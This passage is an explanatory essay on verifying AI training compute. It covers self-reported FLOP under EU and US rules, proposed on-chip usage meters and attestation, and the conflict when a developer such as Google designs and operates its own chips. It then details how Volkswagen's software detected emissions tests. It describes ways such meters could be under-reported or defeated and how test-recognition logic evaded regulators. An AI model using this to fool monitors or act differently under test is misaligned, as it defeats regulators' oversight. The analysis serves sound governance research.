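# When AI chip operators certify their own usage: on-chip metering and the lesson of emissions defeat devices

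## Why the regulated firm may own the measuring instrument

AI chips are processors that do the huge volumes of arithmetic needed to train and run neural networks. Some governments attach legal duties to the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model, and researchers have proposed measuring it with an *on-chip usage meter*, circuitry or firmware that would record how much computation a chip has done, for reporting to an outside party. A few AI developers, however, design the chips they train on. The largest is Google, which designs its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), runs them in its own data centres and trains its Gemini models on them. When European law requires a figure for the computation used to train a model, Google calculates it. If TPUs carried a usage meter, Google would have designed that too.

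Other leading developers mostly rent their computing power. OpenAI gets its computing power primarily from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), a data release from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Much of that hardware comes from Nvidia, so one firm designs the chip, a second runs it and a third trains on it, and each holds records that can be used to check the others' claims. Nvidia publishes the speed of its chips to every customer. The cloud company counts chips and hours because it bills for them, and Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists hardware configuration, power draw and network traffic among the other things such companies already log. If a tenant understated its computation, the cloud company's invoices could contradict it, though the cloud company has reasons to keep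 a large customer happy and may not be honest either. A developer that computes on its own premises has no such billing records.

Any usage report involves a *designer*, who designs the chip and the mechanism that counts its operations; an *operator*, who runs the chips and whose computation the law is meant to measure; and a *verifier*, the regulator or appointed auditor who checks the operator's report. A developer that rents chips shares the operator's role with the cloud company. One company can also fill more than one role. Anthropic gets its computing power mainly from Google and Amazon, which both design chips. When it trains on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, the chip's designer also runs the data centre. When Google trains Gemini, it is the designer, data-centre owner and developer.

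The report could be an *attestation*, a statement signed with a key held in the chip about what the chip is, what software it runs or what it has recorded. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, describes the usual arrangement, in which an attester presents claims about its own state, a verifier checks them, and a relying party acts on the result. The verifier ordinarily trusts the key because a separate chip company vouches for it. In *self-attestation*, the firm being checked designed the chip, vouches for its keys and operates it, so the verifier needs another reason to trust those keys.

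### What the law counts, and who does the counting

Regulators measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply, and the best-known one is in the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the Act's text as of July 2026, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high impact capabilities" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

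Computation appeals to legislators as a regulatory target because it depends on chips, which are physical goods from a handful of suppliers, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. Ansari adds that large training runs need conspicuous infrastructure and power, that governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and that FLOP can be counted. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give an empirical reason: models have improved along a regular curve as developers used more computation, data and parameters. The computation in the largest runs grew more than fourfold a year over a decade. A computation threshold is also convenient to administer, because developers have to allocate chips in advance and can usually tell before a run starts whether it will exceed the regulatory threshold.

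The number is a crude proxy for danger, and it becomes outdated. Ansari objects that the threshold has stayed at 10^25 while frontier training computation has doubled about every six months. The Commission can amend the threshold. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the Commission's own research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that it do so through regular reviews.

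In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the federal reporting duty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models above the same threshold.

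The developer supplies the number. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) tells providers to notify it within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that they will meet it, and to state the estimated FLOP to two significant figures along with the method. Any method will do, so long as the estimate is accurate to within 30% in the provider's own "best judgement". One of the two methods that the Commission describes starts from the hardware:

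C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training computation, N the number of chips, L the duration of use in seconds, H the peak speed of a chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieve. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days at the speed (989 trillion FLOP per second) and utilisation (50%) that the Commission assumes in a worked example.

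For a rented cluster, the chip company publishes the chip's speed (H) and the cloud company's invoices show the number of chips (N) and the hours (L), so utilisation (U) is the figure that depends most on the developer's word. For an internal run on TPUs, all four figures come from Google. H is hard to fudge because outside customers also rent TPUs and can test the published speed, but N, L and U for a given run are internal to Google.

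A small change in U can decide whether a run near the threshold exceeds it. At 40% utilisation instead of 50%, the same 10,000 chips over the same 23 days perform 8 × 10^24 operations, which is under the threshold. The 30% margin has a similar effect, since a provider could report 8 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was just above 10^25. A developer whose run was ten times the threshold would need a much larger misstatement to report a figure below it.

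The Commission's other method estimates training computation from the size of the model and its training data. For many large language models, the total is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. This second estimate is a useful check on the first, but the developer also supplies P and D.

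The Commission's rules also make the total depend on what the computation was for. Even a perfect tally of operations would therefore need the developer's account of their purpose. If a developer uses a model to generate private training data, the computation counts, including the computation behind samples that the developer threw away. If the developer runs the same model on the same chips to test it for dangerous behaviour, the computation need not count, though the arithmetic may be nearly identical. The computation behind failed experiments need not count either, nor need the computation behind a larger "parent" model whose outputs help to train a smaller one.

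In the EU, a regulator can now at least inspect a model to check the figure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce its demands for information with fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, its AI Office may evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, and may send in independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets this access extend to source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. These powers are strong, but they apply to a model that already exists, and a training run that ended months earlier survives only in records. Employee-level access may well include the training logs, but the developer's own systems produced those logs.

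Ansari, writing in April 2026, found that the EU, the US order and the UK's voluntary scheme all relied on self-reported computation, and that none of the three had an independent technical means of verifying it. The powers that began in August add inspectors but no measuring instrument. Erben and colleagues discuss potential methods for filling this gap, including comparing the two kinds of estimate, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters.

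### How much computation runs on in-house chips

Public figures for AI developers' computing power are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, so the institute works from financial filings, analysts' reports, power capacity and spending. It expresses the result in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs equals about 2.3 H100s by this measure.

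Google held around 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Its own TPUs made up almost 4 million, with a confidence interval from 3.1 to 4.5 million. Amazon is the other large in-house chip designer. Meta and Microsoft also have chip programmes but produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia still supplied most of the computing power at every big cloud and internet company except Google.

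Google rents out much of its chip fleet and uses more of it for other products, so only part is available for AI development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Gemini, had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents available in December 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, had DeepMind using slightly under half of Google's total. The newer median implies about a third of the chips Google owned, though some of those chips had probably not been switched on yet, which would narrow the difference. If DeepMind's mix of chips resembles Google's as a whole, a single company designed, ran and used for AI development something like 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or about 6% of all the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025. This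 figure is rough, and nobody outside Google can confirm the assumption about the mix.

The European threshold is small compared with what a fleet of that size can compute. At 50% utilisation and the speed in the Commission's example, 1.6 million H100s would perform 10^25 operations in about three and a half hours. No laboratory puts its whole fleet on one run, since research experiments and services to users take up much of the capacity. Still, a fleet-wide meter would need to be accurate to better than one part in 2,500 over a year, because a discrepancy of that size would equal the threshold. Public estimates are far less precise, since the interval for TPUs alone spans 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

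A company that designs and operates its own chips can also become the designer of chips that others operate. Epoch AI (2026) notes that Broadcom, Google's partner in making TPUs, plans to sell them to outside customers such as Anthropic. If a buyer ran those TPUs in its own data centre, the designer and the operator would be separate companies, which they are not when Google runs TPUs itself.

### From vehicle exhaust to chip meters

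On-chip metering would replace trust in a developer's arithmetic with trust in hardware. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on an August 2024 workshop, describe chips that could support verifiable reports of the computation used without exposing the developer's trade secrets. They argue partly from the small number of companies involved in producing the chips, and the chip designer they name is Nvidia. They also suggest that designers might want to know what customers do with the hardware. That suggestion is reasonable for Nvidia, which sells to the firms a regulator would want to measure, but it gives a verifier much less reassurance when the designer and the customer are the same firm.

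Vehicle regulators have worked under a similar arrangement for decades. Before a manufacturer may sell a new model of car, it must show that the exhaust stays within legal limits for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx). In a laboratory, a driver runs a sample vehicle on rollers through a *test cycle*, a published sequence of speeds, while instruments analyse the exhaust. In the United States the manufacturer runs most of these tests itself and submits the results to the Environmental Protection Agency, which repeats some of them. A *defeat device* is hardware or software that weakens a vehicle's emission controls in normal use while the vehicle still passes its test. The best-known example is the diesel software that Volkswagen admitted to in 2015. With chips, as with cars, a firm that would benefit from a low reading writes the software on which the reading depends.

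No one has yet put on-chip metering into service, so operators have had no such meter to falsify. Ansari rates it as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without working prototypes, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop it and that it would take 4 more years to become widespread enough to be useful. The worry comes from the combination of roles at a company like Google, and it implies no misconduct by Google or anyone else.

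## How an on-chip usage meter would work and who controls each step

Suppose a developer trains a model for 30 days on 10,000 chips. Each chip can perform up to 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and on average achieves 40% of that peak. The training computation is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

The run exceeds the EU threshold by just under 4%. If each of the 10,000 chips had a usage meter, each meter would record about 1.04 × 10^21 operations in a signed statement, and the regulator would add up the statements.

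### From the counter to the regulator

The count would begin in circuitry beside the chip's arithmetic units. AI chips spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. A meter could therefore add each matrix instruction's operations to a running total without counting them one by one. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate a chip's operations from the matrix sizes alone.

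At the rate in the example, an ordinary 64-bit counter would reach its maximum after about 13 hours. Petrie and Aarne (2025) allow 96 bits per chip, enough to count almost 8 × 10^28 operations, in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a design study that the British research agency ARIA commissioned.

Someone also has to decide what counts as one operation. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That is twice its speed on 16-bit numbers, the more precise format used in the European Commission's worked example. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* counts an operation the same way in every number format. A regulator that wanted a different rule would need the meter to record each format separately.

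Firmware, the low-level code that runs a device's components, would read the counter at intervals and keep a running total. The total has to survive a power cut, and nobody should be able to reduce it. O'Gara and colleagues include monotonic counters, which can only go up, among the components that hardware verification would use.

The chip then has to send the total in a form that a remote verifier can check. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how devices do this in general. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published it as RFC 9334. It defines roles and messages but no particular protocol. It divides a device into a *target environment*, which is measured, and an *attesting environment*, which collects and signs the measurements. In a metered AI chip, the training software would run in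 the target environment. The counter, its firmware and the signing key would sit in the attesting environment, where the training software could not reach them.

The signed report would contain the running total, the chip's identity, a measurement of its firmware and a *nonce*, an unpredictable number that the verifier has just sent. The operator can't reuse an old report, because the chip must sign the total and the new nonce together after the verifier's request. The verifier can't tell from the nonce when the chip performed the operations, so to measure the 30-day run, it could request one reading at the start and another at the end, and subtract the first from the second.

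The manufacturer usually vouches for the key with a certificate stating that the private key exists only inside a genuine chip. This is true only if the factory handles keys securely. If the manufacturer generates keys on a separate machine and copies them onto the chips, anyone who keeps a copy can sign any total. A chip that generates its own key avoids the copying, but the manufacturer must still make sure that nobody has substituted another key before it issues the certificate.

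The verifier also has to know what firmware produced the total. As a chip starts up, each piece of code calculates a *hash* of the next piece before running it. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes whenever the code changes. The verifier compares these hashes with *reference values*, the fingerprints of approved firmware. The chain starts from a *root of trust*, a component whose correct behaviour every later check depends on. No earlier component hashes the root of trust, so the verifier has to rely on somebody's assurance that it works correctly. A matching hash also shows only that the chip runs the approved version, so someone would still have to examine and test that version's code to find out whether it counts correctly.

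Finally, the verifier adds up the readings, so it needs a complete list of the chips. In the example, the total would fall below the threshold if the list left out 355 of the 10,000 chips, or if every meter read 3.6% too low.

### Who fills each role

Besides the attester (here the chip), the verifier and the relying party, RFC 9334 defines an *endorser*, which vouches for the device and its key, and a *reference value provider*, which supplies the fingerprints of approved firmware. The verifier checks the chip's evidence against the endorsement and the fingerprints. The table shows who would control each step of a meter reading when the operator buys its chips from a vendor and when it designs its own.

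| Step | Role | Chips bought from a vendor | Chips the operator designed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the operations | Attester | Vendor designs the counter; operator runs the chip | Operator |
| Add up the count in firmware | Attester | Vendor writes and signs the firmware; operator installs it | Operator |
| Sign the total | Attester | Vendor provides the key; operator has the chip | Operator |
| Vouch for the key | Endorser | Vendor | Operator |
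| Supply approved firmware values | Reference value provider | Vendor | Operator |
| Check the evidence | Verifier | Vendor's checking service, the regulator or its auditor | Operator's checking service, unless the regulator or its auditor does the checking |
| Sum the totals over the fleet | Verifier | Operator lists its chips; vendor's sales records can confirm the number | Operator lists its chips; manufacturing partners' records can confirm the number |
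| Act on the result | Relying party | Regulator | Regulator |

An operator that uses a vendor's chips has physical possession of them, but the vendor designed the counter, certified the key and published the reference values. To send a false total, the operator would have to defeat the vendor's hardware or persuade the vendor to help. An operator that designs its own chips can be attester, endorser, reference value provider and verifier at once. The signatures would still be valid, but they would prove only that the total came from the operator.

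Birkholz and colleagues explicitly allow one organisation to combine roles in any way, so an operator could verify its own evidence. They also describe a *passport model*, in which the attester takes its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows only that result to the relying party, much as a traveller shows a passport at a border and not a birth certificate. If the operator ran the verifying service, the regulator could receive a signed statement that the fleet had stayed below 10^25 FLOP without ever seeing the individual readings.

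RFC 9334 gives a sensible reason for owners to endorse their own devices. Someone with physical access to a device can attack it, so a company may prefer to trust only the machines on its own premises. This helps protect the company from outsiders, but a regulator is concerned about the company itself, which could tamper with the chips on its premises without anyone else seeing.

Of the roles a regulator could take over, checking the evidence is the easiest, because it needs only software and the readings. *RATS Endorsements* (2026), a draft supplement to RFC 9334, makes the verifier's owner the authority on how to judge evidence, even where an attester or endorser has suggested a method. But a regulator that ran the verifier would still be comparing the firmware with reference values supplied by the operator. To produce its own, it would need access to the source code, people who could understand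 it, and a way to rebuild the firmware and confirm that the hashes match. To become the endorser, it would have to supervise the factory stage at which each chip receives or generates its key, so the question of who should hold the keys comes up before the operator installs any chips.

### What Google's security chips attest today

Google already uses attestation to protect its data centres. Titan, a security chip that Google designed and announced in 2017, checks a server's start-up firmware and gives the machine a cryptographic identity. Google uses its own systems to check that identity before trusting the machine. Google is therefore the endorser, the verifier and the relying party, which makes sense when the purpose is to keep tampered machines out of its own network.

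Caliptra is a root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed together for chip designers to build into processors and AI chips. It measures the firmware its host chip loads at start-up and signs the result, which a data-centre operator or customer can check. Neither Titan nor Caliptra counts the arithmetic operations an AI chip performs. They could support later steps of a meter reading, such as signing the report and checking the firmware, but a meter would still need a trustworthy counter.

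Caliptra's design is open source, so a regulator could study it without asking Google for access. But studying the design would not show that a particular chip contains the published circuit. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing open designs with physical scans of randomly selected chips, which would need specialist equipment but would not require trusting the chip designer.

### Three designs for the meter

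Ansari compares the three designs in the literature. They differ mainly in how much new hardware they require, and each leaves a different part of the work to the operator.

Ansari ranks a meter that uses the chip's existing counters as the cheapest option, but gives no figure. The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power, according to an analysis by the research organisation RAND that Ansari cites. Engineers use such counters to find out why a program runs slowly. A version for governance would need little or no extra space on the chip.

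Firmware might be enough to turn these counters into a basic meter. Each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processors that handle management and security, and Petrie and Aarne suggest reprogramming such processors for verification. Chips with secure start-up accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so an outside group would need Nvidia's help. Google could install such firmware on its own TPUs, and later change it, without anyone's permission.

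The weakness of this design is that the counters exist for debugging, firmware can reach them, and nobody built them to resist the chip's owner. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) finds that current commercial GPUs have no trustworthy or tamper-evident way to monitor usage. The precision of some counters is also uncertain. Nvidia publishes no accuracy specification for the energy counter on the GA100, the processor in its A100, so *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* uses a tolerance of ±5% taken from the power readings of much older chips. A 5% error would be larger than the margin by which the 10,000-chip run exceeds the threshold. An operation counter should be more precise because it records separate events and doesn't need to sense a current.

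Ansari recommends repurposed counters for domestic regulation in the near term, where providers cooperate. This is reasonable when a cloud company measures its tenants, but less convincing when a developer measures itself, because the regulator wants a meter partly to find out whether the developer is cooperating.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes much deeper changes to the chip. Thousands of small security blocks would sit among the ordinary circuits, each controlling something that the chip cannot work without. Each block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a nonce, which the chip's owner passes to an outside authoriser, who returns a signed licence that adds to the allowance. Each operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one, and the block stops when it reaches zero. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so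 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

Strictly speaking, this is an off-switch, although Ansari includes it among the metering designs. As with a prepaid electricity meter, the authoriser knows how much allowance it has issued, and therefore the most the chip can have done, but not how much of the allowance the chip has used. The main version of a block stores only the authoriser's public key, which an attacker gains nothing by stealing, so the block has no private key with which to sign a total. A block might also control something as simple as data routing, and the operations it counted would then not be FLOP.

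For self-designed chips, the off-switch has one clear advantage over a conventional meter, which is that the operator could not issue its own licences because the authoriser, which could be the regulator, keeps the private key. But the operator would still draw the circuit layout, and any route through the chip that avoided the blocks would have no limits. Petrie proposes auditing the layout, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and imaging them to look for unauthorised changes.

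Ansari identifies two physical weaknesses. The blocks are spread across the chip with no enclosure to protect them, and 40,000 transistors looks like a tight limit once each block includes defences against attack. Defences that stop an attacker from inferring secrets from a chip's power use matter less for a block that holds no secrets, but protection against voltage glitches, which can make a circuit skip a check, would still be necessary. Petrie answers that an attacker would have to glitch thousands of separate blocks successfully.

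### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious design is FlexHEG, described in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). It places each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the *guarantee processor*, which sits between the AI chip and everything outside. One enclosure could also hold several AI chips. The guarantee processor can inspect the data and instructions that pass through it and sign its own reports about them.

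Petrie and Aarne favour building the guarantee processor into the network card that connects a chip to the rest of the cluster, because a company other than the chip's designer can supply that card. A regulator could then trust the meter in an independent company's card without having to trust the AI chip, such as Google's TPU.

The separation is incomplete because a device on the network connection can monitor what enters and leaves the AI chip but not the arithmetic inside. Petrie and Aarne assume that the device can get a local count somehow, such as from performance counters, the code the chip executes, or an estimate based on power use. Using performance counters would make the measurement depend on the chip's designer again. As a check, the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the answers. Petrie and Aarne would like it to compute as fast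 as one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about 0.5% of the chip's capacity.

The EU threshold applies to each model, but adding up every chip's total gives the operator's computation across all models. FlexHEG could also count each model's computation separately. Its guarantee processors would attach a log to all data that moves between chips. The log would list each chip that could have influenced the data and how many operations that chip had performed.

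Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single total, A would receive a total of 3,000, add it to its own 2,000 and record 5,000, although only 3,000 operations took place. The FlexHEG log has a separate entry for each chip. When A receives B's log, it keeps the higher figure for each chip instead of adding the two. The finished model comes with a log of all the computation that could have contributed to it. For a million chips, the log would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips routinely exchange.

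A new count begins with switching the chips off and on again to clear earlier results from memory. Data from outside the cluster also has to be accounted for, since it might contain the results of another training run. The guarantee processor would record a hash of this data, and an auditor could later confirm where it came from.

Even this tally would not match the European rules exactly. It would count every operation since the chip was last switched on, including any safety tests that the Commission lets developers leave out. It could also miss a chip that generated only failed samples of training data and never sent them anywhere, although the Commission wants developers to count discarded samples.

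The cost figures for FlexHEG are mostly targets. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside research effort to produce a working version would cost between $10 million and $100 million. They suggest that developers might tolerate a 1–2% cost increase in ordinary circumstances, or 5% to satisfy regulation, but nobody has measured how much the hardware would add. Ansari considers it an open question how much performance would fall if all of a chip's traffic passed through another processor. Petrie and Aarne address a small part of that question with a rough calculation that encrypting the H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3% of its computing power.

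This design depends entirely on the enclosure, so an attacker who gets inside one defeats the meter for every chip it contains. Manufacturers have used such enclosures for decades to protect small cryptographic processors, but AI chips are harder to enclose because each can give off 1,200 watts of heat and the coolant needs a way in and out. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably break into the best existing enclosures. For verification alone, they would accept an enclosure that reveals tampering without preventing it, because an operator could hardly open thousands of them unnoticed.

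Sealing many chips in one enclosure is easier to engineer than sealing each chip separately, but technicians then cannot replace a chip that fails. Google connects its TPUs in a grid, where one dead chip disrupts the routes between the others. Nvidia's NVL72 racks connect chips through central switches and tolerate a failure better. An enclosure that works for Nvidia's customers may therefore not suit Google.

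### How close these designs are to use

Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement into four levels of readiness. "Currently deployable" mechanisms, such as billing records, power monitoring and physical inspection, have at least a functional prototype. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering work but no basic research, and "speculative" ones lack a clear route to implementation. Ansari rates on-chip metering and FlexHEG's verifiable claims as "requires R&D", the level between those two. Remote attestation is near-term where it builds on commercial security features such as those in the H100, although a version that could withstand a hostile state also requires R&D. The technology for signing a usage total is therefore closer to use than the technology for producing a total that a regulator could trust.

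One FlexHEG prototype exists, but Petrie and Aarne mention that it takes high-resolution measurements of power, so it must infer the computation from them. Papers published since Ansari's April 2026 assessment describe related work but no finished meter. In July, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still listed verifiable reporting of AI activity among the proposals, and it contributes a way to slow chips down.

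Petrie and Aarne estimate that if the meter is built into the chip itself, metered chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unmetered ones in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer begins work. That includes 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to fall out of use. If a manufacturer had begun when their study appeared in April 2025, the shortest estimate would have run to the end of 2028, well past their target of 2027. Retrofitted parts or new firmware could be ready in 2 to 4 years if they proved easy to integrate. The estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years is based on Nvidia's chips. Google decides when to retire its TPUs, so it could replace them faster or more slowly.

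## How Volkswagen's software recognised an emissions test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had emission controls that kept NOx within the American limit on the rollers of a test laboratory, but the engine software turned them down in ordinary driving. The US Environmental Protection Agency's overview *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* counts about 590,000 such cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, with NOx emissions of up to 40 times the standard in normal use. Running the controls fully all the time would have worn out other parts of the car, so the company had a reason to do so only during tests.

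### Why cleaner exhaust wore out the filter

A diesel engine compresses air until it is hot enough to ignite fuel, then injects the fuel. The fuel and air mix only as they burn, and unevenly, so some fuel burns incompletely and leaves soot. The hot combustion also produces nitrogen oxides (NOx). American rules limit both soot and NOx.

*Exhaust gas recirculation* reduces NOx by sending part of the exhaust back into the engine's air intake. This lowers the combustion temperature, so less NOx forms, but the engine produces more soot. A particulate filter traps the soot and obstructs the exhaust as it fills, so about every 500 kilometres the engine has to burn off the deposits with 10 to 15 minutes of very hot exhaust. More recirculation makes these burn-offs more frequent, which strains the filter.

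Volkswagen's first models for this market also had a *NOx trap*, a catalyst that fills with NOx in 30 to 300 seconds. The engine then cleans it by running on a fuel-rich mixture for 2 to 10 seconds, which uses more fuel and again produces soot.

New York's attorney general alleged that the filter would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, when American rules required 120,000. Maryland's attorney general made the same allegation in a parallel complaint, and blamed the soot produced by running the trap and the recirculation often enough to meet the NOx limit. These mileages come from plaintiffs, but Volkswagen admitted the underlying conflict in its 2017 plea agreement with the Justice Department. According to the agreement, supervisors realised they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new NOx limit and attract enough American customers.

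Injecting urea into the exhaust removes NOx more effectively than a trap does. According to the Maryland complaint, Volkswagen considered this for its smaller cars and decided against it in 2006, partly because each car would have needed a urea tank. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, did use urea with its larger 3.0-litre engines. A tank big enough to last the 10,000 miles between services would have taken up boot space, so Audi's engineers kept the tank small and wrote settings that injected less urea on the road than in the test.

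### A test that anyone could look up

The main American test cycle, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds (about 31 minutes) and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour. It imitates a city drive with frequent stops and includes both a cold and a warm start. The test rules specify the speeds the driver follows on the rollers, the temperature of the laboratory and the condition of the car.

Regulators publish all this so that carmakers know what they have to comply with and independent laboratories can repeat the test and expect comparable results. But a test that everyone runs the same way also produces nearly identical sensor readings each time. Ten minutes into the cycle, for example, every car has covered almost the same distance, and no driver has turned the steering wheel.

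The car needed no extra equipment to detect this. Its *engine control unit*, the computer that manages fuel injection and the emission controls, already used the vehicle's speed, several temperatures and the air pressure to run the engine. Volkswagen's plea agreement states that the supervisors knew which published cycles the regulators would use, and that engineers working under these supervisors designed the software to recognise those cycles.

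Keeping the test's speed pattern secret would have made this method harder, but the software could still have detected the motionless steering wheel and the short duration of laboratory tests. Secrecy would also have prevented carmakers from checking their own cars against the same test.

### How the software ruled out a test

The public knew little about how the software worked until 2017, when Contag, Li and colleagues published *How They Did It*, which reconstructs its workings from the code and technical documents. They divide a defeat device into a *monitor*, which determines whether the car's readings rule out a test, and a *modify* part, which changes the engine's behaviour once they do.

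Volkswagen's monitor was called the "acoustic condition", a name that was originally accurate. Fortune (2016) reported New York's claim that the device dated to 1999, when Audi engineers found a way to eliminate diesel engines' clatter at start-up. The quieter engine exceeded European emission limits, so Audi added software that switched the noise reduction off during a test, and used it on cars sold in Europe from 2004 to 2008. Volkswagen's engineers adapted the idea for American cars in 2006. In May of that year, one of them emailed colleagues to warn that the function was "pure" cycle-beating and could not be used in that form.

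In the version that Contag and colleagues describe in most detail, the monitor's output is a single value, which is 1 when the car should behave as if on a test and 0 when it should not. The value could become 1 only as the engine started, and only if the following readings were within range:

- the coolant, fuel and oil were each between −50 and 140 °C;
- the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, roughly the pressure at 2,000 metres above sea level.

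Almost any car starting almost anywhere meets these conditions, so nearly every journey began with the value at 1. The monitor's main function was to detect when to change it to 0. Early versions did so when a set time had passed since the driver first pressed the accelerator beyond a certain point, or when the engine had completed a set number of revolutions. These criteria are crude because they depend on how long the engine has run and hardly at all on how the car has moved.

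A more precise check first appears in firmware from May 2007. The software measured the time since the car first exceeded a low speed, and the distance the car had covered. It then checked whether that distance fell between two stored curves, which gave the smallest and largest distances consistent with a particular test at each moment. Contag and colleagues call each pair of curves a profile. The gap between the curves allowed for small deviations, because no human driver follows a speed pattern perfectly.

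Suppose, with made-up figures, that a profile allows any distance from 5 to 8 kilometres after ten minutes. One driver crosses a town with frequent stops and covers 6 kilometres in that time. The journey still fits the profile, so the emission controls stay fully on, although nobody is testing the car. Another driver joins a motorway and covers 18 kilometres. That is far above the upper limit, so the software rules the profile out for the rest of the journey, even if the driver later gets stuck in traffic and the distance comes back within the limits.

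The motorway driver's car might not switch modes at that moment, because Volkswagen stored several profiles, including one for the American highway test, and the value changed to 0 only when the journey had strayed outside all of them. Bosch's documents for the control unit show no profiles up to the end of 2006, five from May 2007 and seven from January 2009. The extra profiles let one control unit recognise the test cycles of several jurisdictions. Some profiles closely matched a published cycle. In some, the upper curve dropped below the lower one at the end, so no journey could still fit and the car changed to its road settings once the test was over.

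### Why mistakes had to fall on one side

The monitor could make two kinds of mistake. The harmless kind was to mistake an ordinary journey for a test, as it did with the driver crossing the town in the example. The car then ran cleanly for a while and its filter filled up faster. But if the monitor mistook a test for an ordinary journey, the car would exceed the NOx limit during the regulator's test. Contag and colleagues conclude that a monitor need not be perfect as long as its errors are one-sided, which explains why the software treated each journey as a test until something ruled that out.

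Around 2012, parts began to fail in some of the 2.0-litre cars in the United States. According to the plea agreement, Volkswagen's engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, and that the exhaust system was not built to run in that mode for so long. They decided to reverse the logic, so that the car would start in road mode and switch to test mode when the software recognised a test.

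That reduced wear but made the software more likely to miss a test. To improve detection, the engineers activated a function that took the angle of the steering wheel into account, since a driver on rollers has no reason to steer. A supervisor approved it in April 2013. Volkswagen put the function into new cars and added it to existing ones through a software update that employees described to regulators and customers as an improvement.

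Contag and colleagues found a steering check in December 2014 firmware for the Volkswagen Passat. The firmware had ten profiles, and the last three used the check. At least two of those three were much looser than the rest, and one was wide enough to fit ten published test cycles. It would also have fitted a great deal of everyday driving, but the software ruled it out if the steering wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for about a second. The check therefore let Volkswagen cover more tests without leaving the car in test mode on every slow journey.

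### What changed when the test was over

The software used the monitor's value to switch between two sets of engine settings. When the value was 1, it added a fixed correction to the amount of fuel injected, and when the value was 0, it added a correction that depended on engine speed. It also used the value to help select how much fresh air the engine should draw in, and from that it calculated how much exhaust to recirculate.

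The acoustic condition was originally a mechanism for making an engine quieter, and in 2005 it appeared only in the parts of the software that controlled injection and fuel pressure. By March 2009 it had become a general-purpose switch that appeared in ten parts, including air control and the particulate filter. According to the Maryland complaint, the first American models cleaned the NOx trap far more often and recirculated more exhaust in a test than on the road, where they emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of NOx.

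Both sets of settings worked as their engineers intended. The car complied during the official test, so a regulator who measured only the exhaust at that time would have found no violation.

### Searching 900 pieces of firmware

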